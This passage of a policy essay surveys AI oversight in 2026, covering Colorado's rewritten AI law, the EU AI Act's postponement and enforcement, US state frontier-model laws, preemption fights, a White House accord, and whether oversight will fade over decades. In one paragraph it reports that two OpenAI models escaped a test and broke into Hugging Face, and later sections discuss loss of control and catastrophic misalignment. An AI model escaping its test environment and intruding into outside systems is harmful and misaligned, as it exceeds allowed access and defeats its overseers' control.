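- PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revised law usefully shifts attention from the technology to its effects on people.
- The privacy group EPIC, in EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), objects that it removes many important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems.

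Colorado's old AI law had defects. Even some consumer advocates had criticized it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. But fixing an overly complicated law does not seem to have required dropping every duty to check for discrimination in advance. Because the old law never took effect, nobody can measure how much discrimination it would have prevented or what it would have cost.

The working group published its proposal about three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have determined what the new law contains. It probably helped the proposal pass quickly after two years of failure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to a wider worry about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's plan to delay its own. If that is right, a government that retreats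 from AI regulation can encourage others to do the same.

The old law was also an easy target because it had never taken effect, so no auditor had earned money from it, no company had spent years investing in compliance, and no rejected applicant had used it to get a job. The new law is not secure either. In October 2026, enforcement was still suspended and Colorado was about to hold a hearing on the law's detailed rules (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

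### Europe postpones one part and enforces another

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, has separate rules for two kinds of AI, and the two sets of rules have fared very differently. One set covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls part of a medical device. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and delayed them to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

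The immediate cause was that the detailed technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show that they complied hadn't been written. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service has kept up to date, says that the European Commission asked two standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

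The law firm Cooley adds that both the industry and member governments had complained about the pace. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 governments had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for enforcement, a step due the previous August.

Postponing a rule that nobody knows how to follow is reasonable, but Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only delayed the problem. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments are mostly cosmetic. White & Case likewise told businesses, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work they will eventually have to do. So the public will wait longer for protection, and companies will still face most of the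 burden the delay was meant to address. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to justify as a technical necessity.

The same law also tightened some rules. From December 2026, it bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists exemptions, including one for machinery, whose AI requirements will come from a separate law.

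The rules for general-purpose models mostly stayed on schedule. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to examine these models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Technical standards for these models don't exist either, and the Commission hasn't even requested them, but developers could follow a code of practice instead. This is fairly good evidence that the missing standards, and not just a general loss of enthusiasm, delayed the high-risk rules.

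The first months of enforcement were active:

- On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- On September 11, after news of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could even recall AI models. He added that the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported.
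- In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described those and other incidents at AI companies as the rules' first real test.
- In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

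The EU can question AI companies much more easily than it can prove a violation. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU also isn't always the first to hear about problems. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

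### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws aimed specifically at the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
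| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Disclose risks and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, describes the California and New York duties. The compliance website AI Law Tracker lists the New York law as enacted. NewsTalk 600 KCOL reported on the Illinois law in July in *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

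AI oversight has clearly grown from one state law to the next. New York gives companies much less time to report an incident than California does, and Illinois adds a check by someone other than the developer. None of the three states has repealed or visibly weakened its law.

But the companies had already won important concessions. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 the next year. New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after negotiating changes that cut that maximum to $1 million and dropped the ban. The laws may be surviving partly because they mostly require large companies to publish and report information, which costs them little compared with delaying a model.

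It is too early to tell how well any state enforces its AI law. From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state to publish an anonymized summary of the incidents that developers report. It will be a good sign if the summary appears on time and includes incidents that the public didn't already know about. The law also has some protection against becoming outdated, because a state department must recommend updates to its definitions every year, though the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

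The Illinois audits are more vulnerable because they don't begin until 2028, which gives opponents more than a year to weaken the requirement before auditors have earned much from it. If Illinois follows Colorado, legislators will first postpone the audits while they discuss how to simplify them.

### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws don't have to defeat them one at a time. Through preemption, Congress could displace many of them at once.

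In 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. EPIC notes that 40 attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators and public interest groups opposed the ban. Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported it, although Colorado's AI law was one of its main targets. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. State officials strongly defended their power to pass AI laws, whatever they thought of any particular law.

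In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court to do so. Colorado agreed to suspend enforcement of its law before the court ruled on whether it was valid. But Colorado was about to replace the law anyway, so this shows only that a lawsuit can easily delay a law that a state doesn't plan to keep. A state determined to defend its law might respond differently.

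The 2026 proposals offered federal safety measures in return for overriding state AI laws. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override many of those laws but also set national safety rules for advanced models and establish the federal testing center in law. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

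Preemption can strengthen or weaken oversight. A national law with regular audits and a well-funded testing center could protect people better than three state laws that leave government testing to the federal government. But replacing the state laws would be risky if their duties ended immediately while the national ones depended on money that Congress had not yet provided. It would be safer to keep each state duty in force until an equivalent national one was operating.

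### The Accord and the withdrawn models

Some of the strongest recent oversight in the United States came from the White House, which had campaigned against AI regulation. On September 29, 2026, during the surge of public alarm, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, the administration said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. It expects minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

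The Accord is an advance over having no audits, and its deadlines come much sooner than Illinois's. But the auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards. Until the standards are ready, a company and its auditor may have to decide what counts as a satisfactory result. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Both facts suggest that the government will delegate inspection, perhaps with little review of its own.

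Trump announced a new group to coordinate AI policy the week after meeting the companies' leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The group has four leaders and no legal authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its most senior member is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He may allow the industry to set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

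Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for American stockbrokers. That body can fine its members, but a law requires brokers to belong to it and gives the commission power over the body's rules. An AI oversight body without such a law would have trouble disciplining a company that decided to leave.

The administration has also acted forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly stated that it did not create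 a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

In this case, officials repurposed an old law to restrain a company, far more quickly than any of the new AI laws could. This is an example of conversion, though Hacker described conversion as a way to weaken a policy.

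However, nobody outside the government can easily tell whether it used this power well. In November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). American export law also gives companies unusually little opportunity to challenge such decisions in court. The government could use the same power to keep a dangerous model off the market or to punish a company the president disliked. Nothing requires the next official to use it, even against a model more dangerous than the ones Anthropic withdrew.

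### How much rests on law?

Much of this oversight could weaken without any legislature voting for it.

| Form of oversight | What it rests on | Who could weaken it without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| US testing center | An executive decision and yearly funding | The president or the commerce secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | A ministerial decision | Ministers |
| US access to models before release | An executive order and companies' cooperation | The president or the companies |
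| White House Accord | Companies' promises | The president or any company that signed |
| US power to make a company withdraw a model | Export law written for other purposes | Officials who choose not to use it |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State law | State officials who don't enforce them, or a court |
| EU AI Act | EU law | The Commission, by not using its powers |

In the United States, the law largely settles what developers must publish and report, but officials decide whether the government tests a model or keeps it off the market. This division is awkward because a company's account of its own safety tests is much more useful if an independent tester can check it, and the federal center is the least secure institution in the table. The Illinois audits would legally require some checking, but auditors will mainly look at whether a company follows its own procedures and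 might not test its models.

The EU comes closest to having a full set of oversight powers in law, because the Commission can demand information, test a model and penalize its developer under the same act. The results still depend on how many experts the AI Office can hire and how willing the Commission is to confront American companies.

Discretion lets officials act quickly. The White House produced the Accord within weeks of the September alarm, and the Commerce Department acted in June without waiting for Congress, while the EU's high-risk rules had been law for two years and still weren't ready. Acting quickly makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but officials should have to explain afterward what they did and why, and currently they mostly don't.

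### What caused the setbacks?

Fading public attention does not easily explain the timing of these events. Colorado rewrote its law three months after a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast. The EU's postponement took effect in the same month that OpenAI confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face. The American center still had no permanent leader in November, after the largest surge of public alarm about AI so far.

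But people can be concerned about AI without paying attention to how it is overseen. Very few were probably following European technical standards or knew that the testing center existed. Culpepper's account of quiet politics may therefore apply to these decisions, even though AI was in the news every day. If it does, the public had never paid attention to these institutions, so it could not have lost interest in them.

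Party politics is a good explanation for what happened in the White House, but not for what happened elsewhere. When Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, he ended a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which would explain why "safety" disappeared from the center's name. But in Colorado, a Democratic governor and legislature weakened their own party's law by an overwhelming majority, and in Congress, a House committee with a Republican chairman voted unanimously to put the testing center into law.

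Competition is a more general explanation. France had once proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it opposed binding rules for them. This was before Trump returned to office and just after governments had held their first summit on AI safety. Kraus attributes the change to France now having a promising AI company of its own, Mistral, whose founders included a former French minister. Competition with China put similar pressure on Washington, but it also gave the testing center work. A government may cut back on safety rules to compete and still pay for tests of its rival's products. In 2025 the center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

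Concerns about national security have had mixed effects on oversight. They gave officials a reason to restrict powerful models in June, and they probably helped the British institute keep its budget after its name changed. They also encourage secrecy. If security is the reason the American center stopped publishing, the government may be learning more about dangerous models than before while the public learns less. Congress could find out if the center privately briefed the committees that asked about its reports.

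Defects in the AI laws explain much of why Colorado and the EU revised them, and even supporters of regulation accepted that something had to change. Colorado's legislators removed duties, while the EU mostly postponed them. The defects don't explain this difference, which may have depended more on who was involved in revising the laws. Companies had pressed hard for relief in both places.

The growth in oversight doesn't follow public attention closely either. Illinois passed its audit law and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models before the September alarm, although a series of AI incidents had already worried officials. The Accord fits the usual pattern of oversight following public alarm much better. In November 2025, Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* predicted that an AI incident or a startling new ability might revive politicians'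 interest, and advised supporters of safety policy to have proposals ready. When that interest revived ten months later, the White House chose a set of promises that the companies were willing to sign.

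## Would AI oversight follow the same course over decades?

AI oversight would probably follow the same course only in part. AI makes the news for something alarming much more often than banks fail, so public attention has less time to fade. But people can lose interest in frequent failures. And if AI takes over most of people's work, governments may have less reason to listen to worried voters. AI may also change so much within a few years that a slow decline over decades matters less than how good the first rules are.

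### Frequent incidents

A simple invented model illustrates how much the frequency of incidents could matter. Suppose each incident raises public attention to the same peak, and attention then halves every year until the next one. If incidents are *t* years apart, average attention as a share of the peak is (1 − 0.5^*t*) ÷ (0.693 × *t*), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Average attention is about 28% of the peak with one incident every five years, and about 92% with one every three months.

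Full recovery is a generous assumption, since Downs thought people get bored with a problem. The result depends heavily on how the boredom works:

| What each new incident does | Average attention, one incident every five years | Average attention, one every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Restores attention fully | 28% | 92% |
| Restores half of what has been lost since the peak | 14% | 79% |
| Reaches a peak 10% lower than the last one (average over 20 years) | 24% | 11% |

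Frequent incidents still keep attention high in the second case, but in the third the public reacts less to each new one. After five years of quarterly incidents, attention to the next one would peak at only 12% of the original level. The third case is probably too pessimistic because it assumes people never recover their capacity for alarm, but a loss of only 10% per incident is enough to reverse the second case's result.

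There is little evidence on which case is closer to the truth. Public databases recorded 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, according to Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*. That is more than two a day, and hardly any got national attention, so the relevant frequency is how often something new and frightening happens. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists novelty and drama among the features that make an incident likely to enter a database, and the tenth chatbot scandal of the same kind has neither. But Lambert thought the September 2026 alarm spread because a year of incidents had already made people uneasy. If he was right, small incidents can build up concern even when each one seems forgotten.

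A rising count of AI incidents is a poor guide to danger, because people report more incidents when they are already worried. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search data to try to distinguish real increases in risk from increases in reporting caused by worry.

Some harms never produce an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely involve a single event that someone could report. Constant incidents could therefore keep people watching AI while they overlook some of its worst effects.

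### If institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how oversight could weaken even if the public keeps paying attention. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which may matter more.
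2. As AI does more of the work, wages shrink as a share of the economy. In the United States that share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments then get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers.
3. Strikes lose their force. If AI also replaces police officers and soldiers, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.
4. Elections and oversight boards may survive, but the boards struggle to control AI systems too complex for them to follow, and officials lose less by ignoring voters.

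Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on oil money and so depend less on taxpayers. Political scientists dispute how much oil harms democracy, so the comparison is only suggestive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which may be a reason to establish strong AI oversight before governments come to depend on AI revenue.

A milder version of the problem could arrive much sooner. A government that got a tenth of its revenue from five AI companies would hesitate to make one of them withdraw a model, even if its voters still had plenty of power.

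Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the process could reinforce itself but hardly any ways people could resist it, although workers have often fought disruptive technology. His example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The example is not encouraging, because the machines stayed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. But Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to give up their influence quietly. Resistance has the best chance of working early on, while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting.

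He also expects some people to defend AI because they depend on it. More than a billion people use AI, and many companies and workers make their living from it. People tend to fight to keep benefits they already have, so this group could oppose restraint more strongly each year. They would have little reason to mind audits, but a withdrawal like the one forced on Anthropic in June 2026 would be much harder to order if hospitals had built their daily work around the model.

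### Will AI spread slowly enough?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, which would give ordinary institutions time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing new AI methods is faster than turning them into products and changing how people work. Electricity did little to raise productivity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

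"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If such failures make hospitals cautious, regulators will have time to learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media, so the right precedent depends on the use. When a car or plane fails, people can usually tell what went wrong, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Social media's harms are much harder to trace to a product, and regulators have been slow to act on them. Oversight of self-driving cars might therefore last for decades, while oversight of AI companions might never become strong.

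Their argument has important exceptions, some of which they acknowledge. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That exception has become more relevant because AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) notes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI.

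Kapoor and Narayanan propose to counter attackers through resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses instead of restricting models. Hospitals and power grids would get better cybersecurity, and companies that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous requests. This could work well, but it needs public funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US government is bad at both. Fading public attention may therefore weaken resilience more than it would weaken a legal duty on a few developers.

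### Neighbors and workers

A data center can turn some members of a diffuse public into a concentrated interest. In the invented example used earlier, a testing rule was worth $10 a year to each person. A resident who expects a new data center to add $300 a year to the electricity bill has 30 times as much at stake. That resident also knows who else is affected and which council meeting will decide the matter. By mid-2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers.

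Workers can organize too, especially where they already have a union. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on AI in their contract. Studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them if any material they provide was generated by it. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the workers earlier machines replaced. He also thinks the political effect of layoffs depends more on who people blame than on whether AI caused them.

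Meeting these objections doesn't require anyone to test a model. A data center developer could satisfy neighbors by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else, and a studio could satisfy its writers with job guarantees. The opposition might then disappear without any change in safety testing. A legislator who has voted to block data centers may also feel that they have dealt with AI.

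But these groups have voters who turn up, which advocates of safety testing mostly lack. They could trade support with safety advocates, for example by backing a bill that required developers to publish their electricity use and their safety incidents. One could check whether such trades are happening by comparing legislators' votes on data centers with their votes on AI safety bills. If legislators who oppose data centers are no more likely than similar colleagues to support audits, the two causes are largely separate in practice.

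### Cheaper watching and cheaper lobbying

Large companies can pay people to read dull documents all day, which the public usually can't do, but AI reduces that advantage. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues used two AI models to study whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. The models sorted incidents of harm, along with passages about AI from 18,229 securities filings by 328 companies, into 24 types of risk. A human coder who checked samples usually agreed with the main model.

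A person who spent five minutes on each of the roughly 17,500 passages and 15 minutes on each incident would have needed nearly two working years. A university could pay for that much work once, but with AI, a small nonprofit might be able to repeat it every quarter.

The researchers could compare company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. These gaps aren't necessarily illegal, because American law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The share of incidents without disclosure falls from half to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts, not just the type that occurred.

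The models in the study could also read only what somebody had published, a limit that better AI won't remove. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. AI can't find a skipped safety test that appears only in a developer's internal records, so laws that require publication become more valuable as AI makes it easier to review what is published.

AI can also write on behalf of companies. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that drafting may be what these models currently do best in policymaking. A fight over gas appliances in Southern California gives some idea of what might follow:

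- In 2025, the regional air quality board considered phasing out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times story republished by GovTech.
- The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed commenters, at least three said they hadn't written anything, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).
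- CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

The case suggests that a flood of comments can influence a close vote, though a gas utility was also campaigning against the rules, and it is weak evidence about AI. People were also submitting fake comments in bulk before today's chatbots existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted 7.7 million on the other side.

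Small organizations probably gain the most from AI at first. A company that already employs 20 lobbyists saves some money, while a nonprofit with three staff can now respond to every proposed rule. AI could also help ordinary people understand a rule in a minute instead of an afternoon. But AI doesn't solve Olson's problem, because one person's comment still makes almost no difference.

The advantage could then reverse. If anyone can produce 20,000 plausible comments, officials will stop treating comments as a sign of what the public thinks. They may rely more on people they have met, and large companies get far more meetings. Agencies could limit this by verifying who sent each comment and by judging comments on their evidence.

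Regulators are trying AI as well. If it helped them write rules faster, the rules could keep up better with the technology. But SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn actions that relied on AI. An agency that saved months on drafting could lose years in court.

### If the first serious failure can't be undone

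Banks and airlines became safer partly because people survived to learn from each disaster. With ordinary accidents, a few years of weak oversight do limited damage, and the next accident usually brings stricter rules. Stricter rules would come too late after a disaster that society can't recover from, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.

As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is 0.1% under strong oversight and 1% under weak oversight. Over 20 years, the total chance is about 2% if oversight stays strong and more than 10% if it is weak for half of that time. Strengthening oversight again after a scare helps only if the scare is survivable and comes before an irreversible disaster.

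Nobody knows how likely catastrophic misalignment is, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "speculative", meaning that the true probability could be zero and more research might settle the matter. In their 2026 essay, they argue that government action needs stronger justification the more it anticipates harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that made Anthropic withdraw its models in June arguably did all three. They also warn that governments which try to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation will have to demand ever more control over research.

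The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both support. All three would also produce evidence about whether the risk is real, so even someone who thinks the risk is probably zero has reason to support them.

The pace of AI progress affects how far ahead a legislature should plan. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI overseer set up in 2026 will still have important work in 2050, and the histories of banking and aviation are good guides to what could go wrong. If AI transforms the economy within five years, the public may lose interest too slowly for it to matter much, and the main danger will be rules that were too weak or too rigid from the start. Jedlička adds that people may react to the prospect of such a change, as many did in September 2026.

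A legislature can act before it knows which view is right. It could give an overseer secure funding for ten years and require it to revise its tests every few months. The funding would be wasted if the overseer became irrelevant by 2030, but that is a small loss compared with having no competent overseer during the years when AI changed the most.
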